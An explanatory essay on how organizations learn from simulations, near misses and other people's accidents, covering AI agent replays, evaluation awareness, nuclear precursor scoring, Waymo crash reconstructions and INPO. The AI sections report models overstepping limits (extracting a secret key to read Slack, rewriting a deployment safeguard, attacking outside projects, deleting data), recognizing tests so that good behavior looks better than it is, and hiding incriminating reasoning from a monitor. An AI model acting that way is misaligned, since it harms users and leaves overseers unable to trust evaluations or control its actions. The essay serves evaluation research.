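*MCP-Persona* (2026) tested code that imitates real tools. For a fair comparison, the researchers worked out what state each real tool was in before a recorded action and gave the imitation the same state. Their method's replies were about three times as similar to the real ones as those of a simpler imitation, which tended to produce generic error messages instead of the real server's specific codes. Rahman and colleagues found that failing tests and error messages were the main reason software agents recovered from mistakes, so an agent that trains on vague errors gets less practice at recovering.

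A simulated tool can also accept mistakes that the real one would not. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) cites research in which models understood a request and picked the right tool, but filled in the tool's settings in the user's language when the software required a fixed format. A language model simulating the tool might well accept "mañana" as a date, while a real booking system would reject it.

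Simulated customers raise similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes the gap between how simulated and real users behave, such as whether they ask for clarification and how they react to errors, from the gap between an automatic score and what a real customer would think. For example, simulated customers who never lie would not expose an airline agent that skips its checks.

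Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 takes under ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Tools that only look things up can be real, but any tool that changes something returns a made-up reply, so the tests do not cover side effects or the behavior of the bank's underlying systems. Nubank still decides whether to deploy an agent based on results with real customers.

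This gap is important for irreversible errors. Suppose PocketOS had rehearsed with an imitation of Railway's interface, based on its own understanding of its access token. The imitation would have rejected a command to delete the volume, and the agent would have learned that the command was harmless.

### Predicting behavior before release

Simulated results are most useful if they predict what will happen in real use. OpenAI has tested whether they do, using a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Researchers take past conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off before the model's reply, and have a new model write that reply. They then count the undesirable replies and use the rate as a forecast.

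OpenAI registered simulation-based forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behavior before it had the real rates. For behaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts. Among behaviors that changed this much, the simulation's forecast was closer to the real rate than the previous rate was in 8 of 11 cases, though chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 11% of the time.

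Those forecasts were for conversations. Tool use is harder to replay, because a command's result depends on files and services that may have changed since. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. A language model imitated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the original workspace. To check realism, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, compared each replay with the original record and guessed which was real. It mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

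OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 Astra runs (0.063%) for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 (0.135%) for Sol. In one run, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that allowed deployments only from reviewed code. The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be chance, so Astra probably behaves better than Sol on tasks like these. The absolute rates are less certain, because they depend on the simulated tools and on what the monitor detects. OpenAI also cautions that its staff's tasks differ from its customers'.

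### When an agent recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests and sometimes told the testers so. Implausible details, contradictory tool replies or a suspiciously convenient temptation can reveal a test. An agent that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would in real work.

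The GPT-6 Astra card gives several measurements, all of which count only the runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test:

| Setting | Model | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Real coding tasks at OpenAI | Mixture of models | 0.76% |
| Replays of those tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replays of those tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's tests | GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27.7% |
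| Apollo Research's tests | GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | 41.1% |
| Apollo Research's tests | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |

Models seem to recognize replays of real work as tests less often than they recognize tests written to catch misbehavior. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed awareness of being tested and the time for testing was short.

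A simple calculation shows how much evidence awareness can remove. Suppose an agent recognizes a fraction *q* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then *n* tests without a failure are worth only $n(1-q)$, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the real failure rate of

$$\frac{3}{n(1-q)}$$

If an agent completes 30,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 if it recognizes none of them as tests, 1 in 5,000 if it recognizes half, and 1 in 100 if it recognizes 99%.

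Even a small *q* can undermine the tests if the agent recognizes the ones that matter most. Suppose 1% of the tests offer a real opportunity to do harm, and the agent recognizes exactly those as tests. Then *q* is only 1%, but the results provide no evidence of how the agent would behave if it had such an opportunity at work.

OpenAI partly addressed this by excluding tasks where either model had mentioned a test. In the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, objects that Astra may often recognize a test without writing that it has. He also points out that Sol's difficulty in telling replays from originals does not show that Astra would have the same difficulty. He suggests using Astra to judge replays of Sol's work, which OpenAI could do without waiting for a record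 of Astra's real use.

Mowshowitz and his critics disagree most about how to interpret Astra's perfect score on an OpenAI test. OpenAI gave each model a difficult hacking task and, as a trap, the chance to attack nearby systems it had no permission to touch. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of one set of tests, and Astra in none. Mowshowitz found the sudden drop to zero alarming because a model that recognizes traps would produce the same result. Isaac King objected that Mowshowitz would have treated any number as bad news. Mowshowitz replied that he would have welcomed a more gradual fall that matched the other evidence.

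King has a point, since a test that can only count against a model is a poor test. But we would expect zero attempts both from a model that respects boundaries and from one that spots traps. The result is therefore good evidence that Astra is not like Sol, but weak evidence about which explanation is right.

An agent's awareness that it may be in a simulation can also make bad behavior hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and still did so in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. The results are much less worrying if Astra attacks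 only when it rightly believes that nothing is real.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real environment as a simulated one. The institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. An agent trained only in simulators has some reason to suspect that it is in another one, and if it acts on that suspicion at work, it can cause real harm.

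The problem was still growing in November 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

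Human trainees also know when they are in a simulator, and the training still helps them, mostly because it tests skill. A student pilot can't fake a good landing, even knowing that the runway is a picture. The same is true of an AI agent's skills, provided the simulator is accurate. Recognizing the simulator becomes a problem when a test is meant to show what a person or agent will choose to do when nobody seems to be checking.

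Aviation would not rely on simulators for that either. An examiner in a simulator would probably not have discovered how many helicopters flew too high on Route 4, because crews who know that someone is grading them are likely to watch their altitude. The evidence came from tracks of ordinary flights. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, which could provide similar evidence about agents. But the monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

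## Asking what would have happened: counterfactual analysis of past events

Besides using simulators, an organization can take a past event, imagine changing one part of it, and work out what would have followed. Psychologists call such a counterfactual upward if the imagined outcome is better than the real one, and downward if it is worse. Suppose a helicopter and an airliner pass too close to each other in daylight. "They would have had more room if the controller had told the helicopter to wait" is an upward counterfactual, and "They would have collided if it had been dark" is a downward one.

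An agent can use upward counterfactuals, which imagine a better outcome, to identify possible changes, and downward counterfactuals, which imagine a worse one, to see how much could depend on those changes. These stakes are easy to overlook after a near miss because nothing bad happened.

### Which pilots learn from a close call

Morris and Moore (2000), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, studied which pilots drew lessons from dangerous incidents. They expected pilots to learn most from counterfactuals about how their own actions could have led to a better outcome, such as "I would have stayed clear if I had checked my altitude." They also expected pilots who answered to superiors in an organization to learn less, because those pilots would be less willing to criticize themselves.

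In the first study, the researchers analyzed reports that experienced pilots had filed with NASA after real incidents. In the second, they randomly varied whether college students flying a simulator were accountable to an organization for their performance. Both studies supported both predictions.

Each study makes up for a weakness in the other. A professional pilot may learn a lesson and leave it out of the report, so the first study can't separate learning from candor. Random assignment makes the second study better evidence about cause, but a student in a laboratory has no career to protect. The pattern appeared even in reports that went to NASA and not to an employer, so confidentiality may protect pilots from punishment without making them more self-critical.

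The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. Markman and Tetlock, in *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, compared people accountable only for their results with people accountable for how they made their decisions. The second group's reactions differed more between a clear win and a win that had nearly been a loss. Dillon and Tinsley's participants mostly missed that distinction. A supervisor who asks how a pilot made decisions, and not only how the flight ended, may therefore learn more from a near miss.

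However, self-criticism has a drawback for the organization. *Choosing remedies after accidents* (Morris, Moore and Sim, 1999) investigated why organizations so often respond to accidents with plans that only correct human error. Many participants chose remedies aimed at people after generating counterfactual thoughts, even in a setting where such remedies were not otherwise appealing. After the 2025 collision near Washington, it is easier to imagine the helicopter crew looking at the right airplane than to imagine Route 4 running somewhere else, but moving the route would have protected every later crew as well.

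Upward counterfactuals are also of little use to someone who will never face the situation again, according to the review *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*. An agent that acts only once may be in this position, in which case its lesson is useful only if it reaches another agent or a person who can change the conditions.

### Searching the past for worse outcomes

People rarely think of downward counterfactuals, in which a past event turns out worse, on their own. Gordon Woo, a risk analyst at the catastrophe-modeling firm Risk Management Solutions, cites a finding that nine in ten counterfactual thoughts are upward, meaning that the event turns out better. Woo's *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019) proposed deliberately searching for downward ones. The firm had earlier worked with the insurance market Lloyd's on *Reimagining History* (2017),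 which examined, for example, what would have happened if the wind had blown onshore during the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident.

The search starts from a real event. An analyst suggests a plausible change that would have made the loss worse, perhaps by 10%. The next analyst adds another, and the group continues around the table until nobody can think of a further plausible change. Woo suggests varying the event's timing, location and energy, and the decisions people made during it. The first trial of the exercise took place at a workshop in Singapore in August 2019, with 28 participants.

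Changing only the time of a past event can greatly change its death toll. The earthquake that struck Nepal on April 25, 2015 killed about 9,000 people and destroyed 5,000 school buildings. It happened just before noon on a Saturday, the one day when all schools were closed. Woo puts the chance of such an earthquake happening during lessons at about 20%, and estimates that more than 25,000 people might then have died in the schools. A planner who looked only at the actual deaths would badly underestimate the danger of Nepal's school buildings.

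Woo's other main example is the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 26, 2004, which killed 230,000 people. In 1999, researchers studying coral published evidence that an 1833 earthquake off Sumatra was larger than previously thought, with a magnitude of 8.8 to 9.2. Most of its tsunami had spread into open ocean. If the rupture had been about 1,000 kilometers farther northwest, the waves would have headed for India and Sri Lanka, as they did in 2004. Three months before the disaster, a US Geological Survey model allowed for a magnitude 9.2 earthquake along that zone, but it covered only ground shaking, not tsunamis. The waves took about two hours to reach southern India, so even an improvised warning system could have saved many people.

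Woo chose these examples knowing what happened later, which makes the search look more powerful than it is. He also shows how four steps could have led from a 1999 airliner crash to the attacks of September 11, 2001. But the same crash could lead to thousands of other imagined disasters, most of which have never happened. Woo recognizes that the combinations multiply quickly and recommends concentrating on the most plausible ones. He says the aim is to assess risks rather than predict disasters. That defense is reasonable when one precaution, such as stronger school buildings, protects against many of the imagined disasters. It helps less in choosing among precautions that each protect against only one. The search also depends on having a record to start from, and would not have pointed to the 2004 disaster without the evidence about 1833.

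Where a good simulator exists, analysts can also estimate how likely the worse outcomes are. Woo describes a study that used a climate model to generate many alternative versions of the weather between 1981 and 2015. It found that southeast England had a 7% chance each winter of at least one month breaking the existing rainfall record.

A computer can also search for the worst case directly by repeatedly adjusting the starting conditions while keeping them close to those observed. For the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, this method produced a heatwave 3.7°C hotter than the worst in an ordinary set of 75 simulations. It finds extremes efficiently but does not show how probable they are, and it may reach them by exploiting errors in the model.

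### How American regulators score a nuclear near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has quantified downward counterfactuals for decades. In 1978 a review committee recommended analyzing operating events that could have led to an accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a second inquiry also called for systematic study of operating experience, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program. A precursor is an event that brought a reactor closer to core damage, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and starts to break down.

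The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the steps. Reactor owners must report certain events, and a contractor drops about 85% of these reports in a first screening. For each remaining event that needs a detailed analysis, an analyst starts with a computer model of that plant. The model's event trees branch according to whether each safeguard works after something goes wrong, and its fault trees show the combinations of broken parts and human errors that would defeat a safeguard. The analyst changes the model to match the event, calculates the chance of core damage, and then considers whether the crew could have repaired or worked around the failures. Other analysts review the work, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor.

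For an event such as a sudden shutdown, the result is a conditional core damage probability:

$$\text{CCDP} = P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{the initiating event and the failures that occurred})$$

It extends the barrier arithmetic for near misses by assigning a failure probability of 1 to each barrier that failed. Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. The other generator works, and the fuel is unharmed. If the working generator fails 5% of the time, and the crew restores power too late in 10% of those cases, the conditional probability of fuel damage is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

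This calculation takes what went wrong as given but allows for the chance that what went right might not have. If the analyst also took the second generator's success as given, the calculated probability of fuel damage would be zero, because the fuel was in fact unharmed.

Sometimes inspectors find a broken safeguard before it is needed. The analyst then calculates the chance of core damage while the fault existed and subtracts the plant's normal chance for the same period. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally counts an increase of at least 1 in a million as a precursor. A precursor is "important" if the increase is at least 1 in 10,000. If it is at least 1 in 1,000, the precursor is "significant" and the NRC reports it to Congress.

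In February 2002, an inspection at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found cracked, leaking nozzles on top of the reactor vessel. The leaks had corroded a cavity in the vessel's steel head. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only the stainless-steel lining still held in the cooling water. One crack had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

Later that year, the owner found two further problems. After a large leak, the plant's emergency pumps would eventually have to draw spilled water from a sump on the floor of the reactor building. Loose debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the sump's screen, and debris in the water could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

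NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put all three problems into the plant's model for the year before the discovery. The lining had held, so the analysts needed to know how easily it might have burst. Experts estimated how large the cavity had been a year earlier, and the analysts combined this with estimates of how fast such cavities grow. They then did what was in effect a downward counterfactual search with probabilities attached, generating many possible versions of the cavity and comparing each with the strength of the metal to see whether the lining would have burst and how big the hole would have been.

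| Event | Usual probability in the model | Probability for Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|
| Small break, per year | 0.0005 | 0.17 |
| Medium break, per year | 0.00004 | 0.015 |
| Large break, per year | 0.000005 | 0.03 |
| Sump fails after a large break | 0.00005 | 0.2 |

The most dangerous sequence was a large break followed by a clogged sump. The analysts estimated an 80% chance that the clog would make the pumps fail, so the probability of this sequence was about 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048. Adding the other sequences brought the total to 0.006. That made the event a significant precursor, and as of July 2024 it was still the most recent one on the NRC's list.

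Nobody can rerun the year to check that number. The lack of an accident is also almost no evidence about it, because even if the number is right, 994 out of 1,000 plants in the same condition would have gotten through the year without core damage. The analysts instead varied their assumptions, and their estimates ranged from around 5 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10, depending mostly on how likely the sump was to fail. That range is wide, but all of it is above the threshold for a significant precursor.

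Scoring the problems together was important because a clogged sump does little harm unless cooling water escapes, and the corroded head made that far more likely. The NRC's usual inspection process scores each failing separately, so it can miss such combinations. The precursor program can miss some too. Owners don't normally have to report the failure of a piece of equipment when a backup of the same kind is available, so an analyst may not know that two such failures overlapped.

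According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), owners filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of those events and found nine precursors, and an inspection finding added a tenth. The program identified 74 precursors in 2015–2024, the fewest for any ten-year period in its history. The NRC interprets the lack of any significant increase as evidence that its oversight is effective.

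That seems too confident. With about seven precursors a year, a moderate increase would be hard to detect. The count is also a poor measure of total risk, because two losses of outside power accounted for about 65% of the decade's precursor risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as one of the other 72 precursors. Failures of emergency generators, which matter most when outside power is lost, produced 16 precursors in the latest three years, tying the program's record.

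An AI company could score its agents' near misses the same way, but it would need to know how often each remaining safeguard fails, and the Agent Incident Registry is little help with that.

### Putting a different driver into a fatal crash

The nuclear analysts kept the decisions made at the plant fixed and varied the chance events. Developers of a new driver or agent usually want to know what would have happened if their system had made the decisions instead.

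Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), who all worked for Waymo, tried this with the company's driving software in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*. They reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers and other road users, then simulated them with the software in control of one of the vehicles. According to Claims Journal (2021), the 72 crashes all happened from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran a small taxi service, and 20 involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

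Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) counts 91 simulations, because in some crashes the software could take either of two roles. In 52 simulations, it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and it avoided all 52. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. 9to5Google gives the results for that role as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers:

| Waymo's role | Simulations | Avoided | Made less severe | Neither |
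|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responded to it | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks. In one crash, a human driver was speeding and ran a red light, so any driver who obeyed the speed limit and the light would have avoided it. Still, the result shows that the software would not have repeated these mistakes, which cause a great many deaths when human drivers make them. The second row is a harder test because the danger came from someone else.

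Even there, the reconstruction shows only what the other driver did when facing the original car. A more cautious car might have braked earlier, and the other driver might then have turned sooner or not at all. Claims Journal's *Alphabet's Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021) reported that Waymo conceded people might misread an autonomous car or react to it differently. This matters little if the software keeps its car too far away for an encounter, but more when both drivers have a second or two to react to each other.

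The 82% figure also needs a baseline, since an attentive person might have avoided many of the same crashes. Waymo later ran reconstructed crashes with a model of an ideal human driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. The model starts from the same situation as Waymo's software and takes over when the conflict begins, so the comparison measures only how well each reacts and leaves out any benefit from having driven more carefully beforehand.

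Reconstructing human crashes can't reveal accidents that only the new driver would have. Suppose the software prevents 90% of today's fatal crashes but causes a new kind of fatal crash as often as the old ones occurred. Reconstructions would show a 90% improvement, but the roads would be slightly more dangerous. Real driving is the only way to find some of these failures. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reviewed 45 serious crashes involving Waymo's cars and attributed most of them to human error. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened in Austin, when a front wheel came off the car. Rerunning old human crashes with better software would not have predicted the wheel failure or Waymo's school-bus violations in the same city.

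### Reweighting old runs

Waymo needed a simulator because its software would have driven differently from the people in the records. An organization with many records can sometimes evaluate a new policy without a simulator, by giving more weight to past runs in which people happened to do what the policy would do. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

Suppose operators chose at random between two actions in 10,000 past runs, with a 95% chance of A and a 5% chance of B. They chose B in 500 runs, and 10 of those ended in a serious failure. To estimate the failure rate of a policy that always chooses B, we count each B run 1/0.05 = 20 times and each A run zero times. The estimate is 20 × 10 / 10,000 = 2%, the same as the share of failures among the B runs.

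With several steps, the weights multiply. Let $\beta$ be the policy that produced the records and $\pi$ the new one. If run *i* had situations $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, its weight is

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and the estimated average reward of the new policy over *N* runs is

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i R_i$$

The probability of a whole run depends on the policy's choices and on how the environment responds to them. The environment's part is the same under both policies, so it cancels out of the ratio. The method's main appeal is that analysts can use it without knowing how the plant or the software works.

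The price is that most runs become useless. If operators chose B 5% of the time at each of three steps, the share of runs with B every time is

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

or 1 in 8,000. Out of 80,000 runs, only about ten would say anything about a policy that always chooses B. Even if none of those ten ended in a serious failure, the policy's failure rate could still be as high as 26%. By the rule of three, showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 matching runs without a failure, and so about 240 million runs in all.

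The method works better for small changes to a policy. Suppose a new version of an agent always makes the same choice in a given situation, and the old version made that choice 99% of the time. Over 200 steps, about 13% of the old runs match the new version at every step. If the old version agreed only 95% of the time, the share falls to about 1 in 29,000.

If the operators never chose B, no weighting can help. The problem is poor coverage, which means that the records lack situations a new policy would meet or actions it would choose. Poor coverage also limits any training on logged data. It is worse in high-stakes work because careful operators avoid the actions whose danger an analyst would like to measure.

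The records must also contain whatever the operators based their choices on. Suppose action B fails 1% of the time in good weather and 20% in bad weather, and half of all days are bad. The operators use B only on good days, but nobody records the weather. B would fail 10.5% of the time if it were used every day, but its failure rate in the log is 1%, and more data would only narrow the error bars around that wrong figure.

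AI agents have an advantage over human operators in counterfactual analysis because a developer can save everything an agent saw and the probability the model gave to each action. Nobody then has to guess why the agent chose one action over another. But this helps only if the developer saved the probabilities and the model chose with some randomness.

### What would have happened in one particular run

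Importance weighting estimates how a policy would do on average, but not whether a different action would have prevented a particular accident. For that, an analyst needs a causal model, which specifies how each event follows from earlier events and from hidden circumstances such as the weather or a worn part. In a three-step method described by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the analyst infers the hidden circumstances from what happened, changes the action in the model, and predicts the outcome under the same circumstances.

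The physics of braking makes a simple example. A car traveling at 20 meters per second starts to brake 30 meters before an obstacle and hits it at 10 meters per second. Nobody measured the road's friction $\mu$, but the speed at impact reveals it:

$$\mu = \frac{20^2 - 10^2}{2 \times 9.8 \times 30} \approx 0.51$$

With this friction, the car would have stopped in time only if it had started braking more than 40 meters from the obstacle. If it had started at 35 meters, it would still have hit the obstacle at about 7 meters per second. This answer is better for this road than an average over all roads would be, because it uses the friction inferred from the crash.

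The answer is believable because the physics of braking is well established. Without such knowledge, even unlimited data may not be enough. Suppose an organization assigns actions A and B at random, and each ends in failure half the time. At least two different worlds would produce these results:

- Half of all runs are doomed and fail under either action, while the rest succeed under either.
- Half of all runs fail only under A, and the other half fail only under B.

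Suppose an agent takes action A and fails. Experiments on similar runs cannot determine whether action B would also have failed or would certainly have succeeded, because each run happens only once and shows the result of only one action. Simulators have the same problem. Two programs can produce identical statistics but disagree about what would have happened in a particular run because they use random numbers differently. *Peculiarities of Counterfactual Point Process Generation* (Großmann, Mukherjee and Vollmer, 2024) uses standard simulation algorithms to generate alternative histories of events over time and highlights differences between the algorithms.

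Data can still narrow the answer. If A fails 10% of the time and B only 2%, then at least 8% of all runs must fail under A but succeed under B. So B would have prevented at least 80% of the failures that happened under A, whatever the hidden mechanism. That may well be enough for an investigator deciding whether to recommend B, but the remaining 20% may matter a great deal to a court deciding whether A caused one particular death.

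### Restarting an agent from a saved point

A developer can return a software agent to an earlier point in a run and have it do something else, which no accident investigator can do with an aircraft. The developer saves the state of the virtual computer during the run, including its files, its running programs and the agent's conversation, and restores it later.

Suppose an agent deleted a folder and lost a customer's data. A developer restores the agent and its environment to the moment before the deletion 50 times, and each time makes the agent list the folder's contents first. She then restores them another 50 times and repeats the original deletion. If 3 of the first 50 runs lose data and 45 of the second 50 do, listing the contents first would usually have prevented the loss. She needs the second group because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and the programs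 around them may vary too, so a run could avoid the loss by luck rather than because of the new action.

Such a test could check judgments that people now make by reading logs. Rahman and colleagues' annotators made a counterfactual claim when they decided that a step had led away from any workable path. Restarting the agent before and after that step would show how much its chance of success fell.

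Work from 2026 has mostly changed the agent or its surroundings rather than a single action. OpenAI, for example, replays past conversations and coding tasks to see how a new model behaves in situations that earlier models faced, which is closer to Waymo's crash reconstructions than to a test of one decision.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident and moved the software's tests to a temporary database. All 15 runs with this change were harmless. If the change had made no difference and models had still wiped the data about half the time, the chance of 15 harmless runs in a row would have been only about 1 in 33,000. This is strong evidence about what makes the situation dangerous, and it suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on the agent becoming more careful.

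A restart still can't show what would have happened in the original run if the agent had acted differently. Fixing the model's random numbers may reproduce the original text exactly, but once the agent takes a different action, the same random numbers apply to a different conversation. The developer instead learns how likely each outcome is from that point on. This is usually more useful, since the random numbers will be different when another agent reaches a similar point.

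The saved state is also incomplete if the agent used anything outside the virtual computer. A copy of the developer's machine at PocketOS would have contained the agent's conversation and its access token, but not Railway's servers. A safe restart would have needed an imitation of Railway's interface, and whoever built it could have repeated PocketOS's mistake about the token. The agent may also recognize the replay as a test, as Astra sometimes did.

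Restarts can also help measure the risk of rare disasters, much as the NRC's conditional probabilities do, but with real runs in place of a fault tree. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting into a dangerous state, such as having a deletion command ready to run that it hasn't checked, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster from there. The overall risk is 1 in 10,000, so 2,000 ordinary test runs have about an 82% chance of showing no disaster. If the developer instead makes 1,000 ordinary runs, about ten will reach the dangerous state. Restarting 100 times from each of those ten points gives another 1,000 runs, about ten of which will end in disaster. Multiplying the two observed rates gives an estimate of the overall risk, still using about 2,000 runs in total.

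Weather researchers use a similar method to study extreme storms and rainfall. They make slightly varied copies of the simulations that seem to be heading toward an extreme, continue running them, and give each copy less weight so that the final probabilities are correct. For an agent, the estimate is still rough, because all the disasters come from about ten original runs. It also covers only disasters that pass through a state the developer has recognized as dangerous. At PocketOS, a developer would not have seen danger in an agent holding a token for routine work on web domains.

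## How organizations learn from other people's accidents

Vicarious learning lets an organization learn about serious failures from another organization's accident without suffering the harm itself. The outcome of an accident is also known, whereas an analyst studying a near miss has to work out how it might have ended. But the lessons still have to reach the people who need them, and in the 1970s the American nuclear industry had no dependable way to share them.

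### The warning before Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the water supply to a steam generator, which carries heat away from the reactor. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded until a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.

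The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the cooling water under pressure. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge whether the reactor had enough water. With the valve stuck open, however, the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system could start to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose even though the reactor was losing water. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators interfered with them, apparently because the level looked high. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a second valve behind it and stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the event did no serious harm.

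Eighteen months later, on March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that a control-room light had misled the operators because it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not that it had closed. The operators saw the water level rising and cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for more than two hours, and much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the water.

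Several people had foreseen this. After Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. This was an accurate downward counterfactual, a description of how the event could have been worse. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the company warned that operators needed more precise instructions. An NRC official pointed out the likely error in January 1978. That April, an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, sent Babcock & Wilcox his analysis, and the company took nine months to reply. Neither the company nor the NRC passed any of these warnings on to the plants. Babcock & Wilcox also didn't tell its customers that relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times.

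A letter might not have been enough. The President's Commission found that the analysts who screened reports from other plants for Three Mile Island had no nuclear background and no instructions for screening them. Their summaries could take months to reach the training department and then wait there for months more. The department held one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants. The utility had not learned much from the plant's own experience either. When the plant's relief valve stuck open a year earlier, the utility responded by installing the misleading light.

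The commission estimated the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $1.86 billion, assuming the utility could repair the plant. A clear page of instructions could have prevented most of that cost if the operators had read it and practiced with it.

### How INPO screens lessons and presses them on its members

In December 1979 the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that sets standards for plants and checks whether they meet them. One of its first jobs was to read event reports for all the utilities. American plants were sending several thousand of these reports a year to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which recognized that screening them all would be expensive for any single utility.

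INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982) explains how an experienced reviewer classified each report as significant, not significant, or significant under certain conditions. An event was significant if, for example, two or more failures had a common cause, or if it could have been a greater threat under different plant conditions. Davis-Besse's stuck valve would have qualified under the second criterion, because the reactor had been at such low power.

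INPO discarded a report only if a second, independent reviewer agreed that it was not significant. Suppose that 175 of 5,000 reports a year are significant, and that each reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of those. One reviewer would lose about 17 significant reports a year, but two would lose only about two, as long as they didn't tend to overlook the same ones.

INPO expected 3–4% of events to reach the next stage, where analysts worked out what other plants should do. INPO color-coded the resulting reports to show how urgently plants should read them. The recommendations described what a plant had to achieve and left the details to its engineers, who had to judge whether the problem could occur in their equipment. INPO then checked the engineers' work during its regular evaluations of the plants.

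These follow-up checks are a large part of why plants act on the lessons. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) described them when it considered whether the oil industry should copy INPO. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years, and many of them worked at other plants, so they also took ideas back to their own sites. Once a year, INPO's president met the heads of all 26 nuclear utilities in private and read out a grade for every site, from 1 (the best) to 5. The chief executive of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades and charged better plants lower premiums.

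INPO could also help remove managers. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel assembled by INPO condemned the owner's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

INPO still works in much the same way, with 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The World Association of Nuclear Operators does similar work internationally. Its *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* says that members are expected to carry out the reports' recommendations and that visiting teams judge how well they have.

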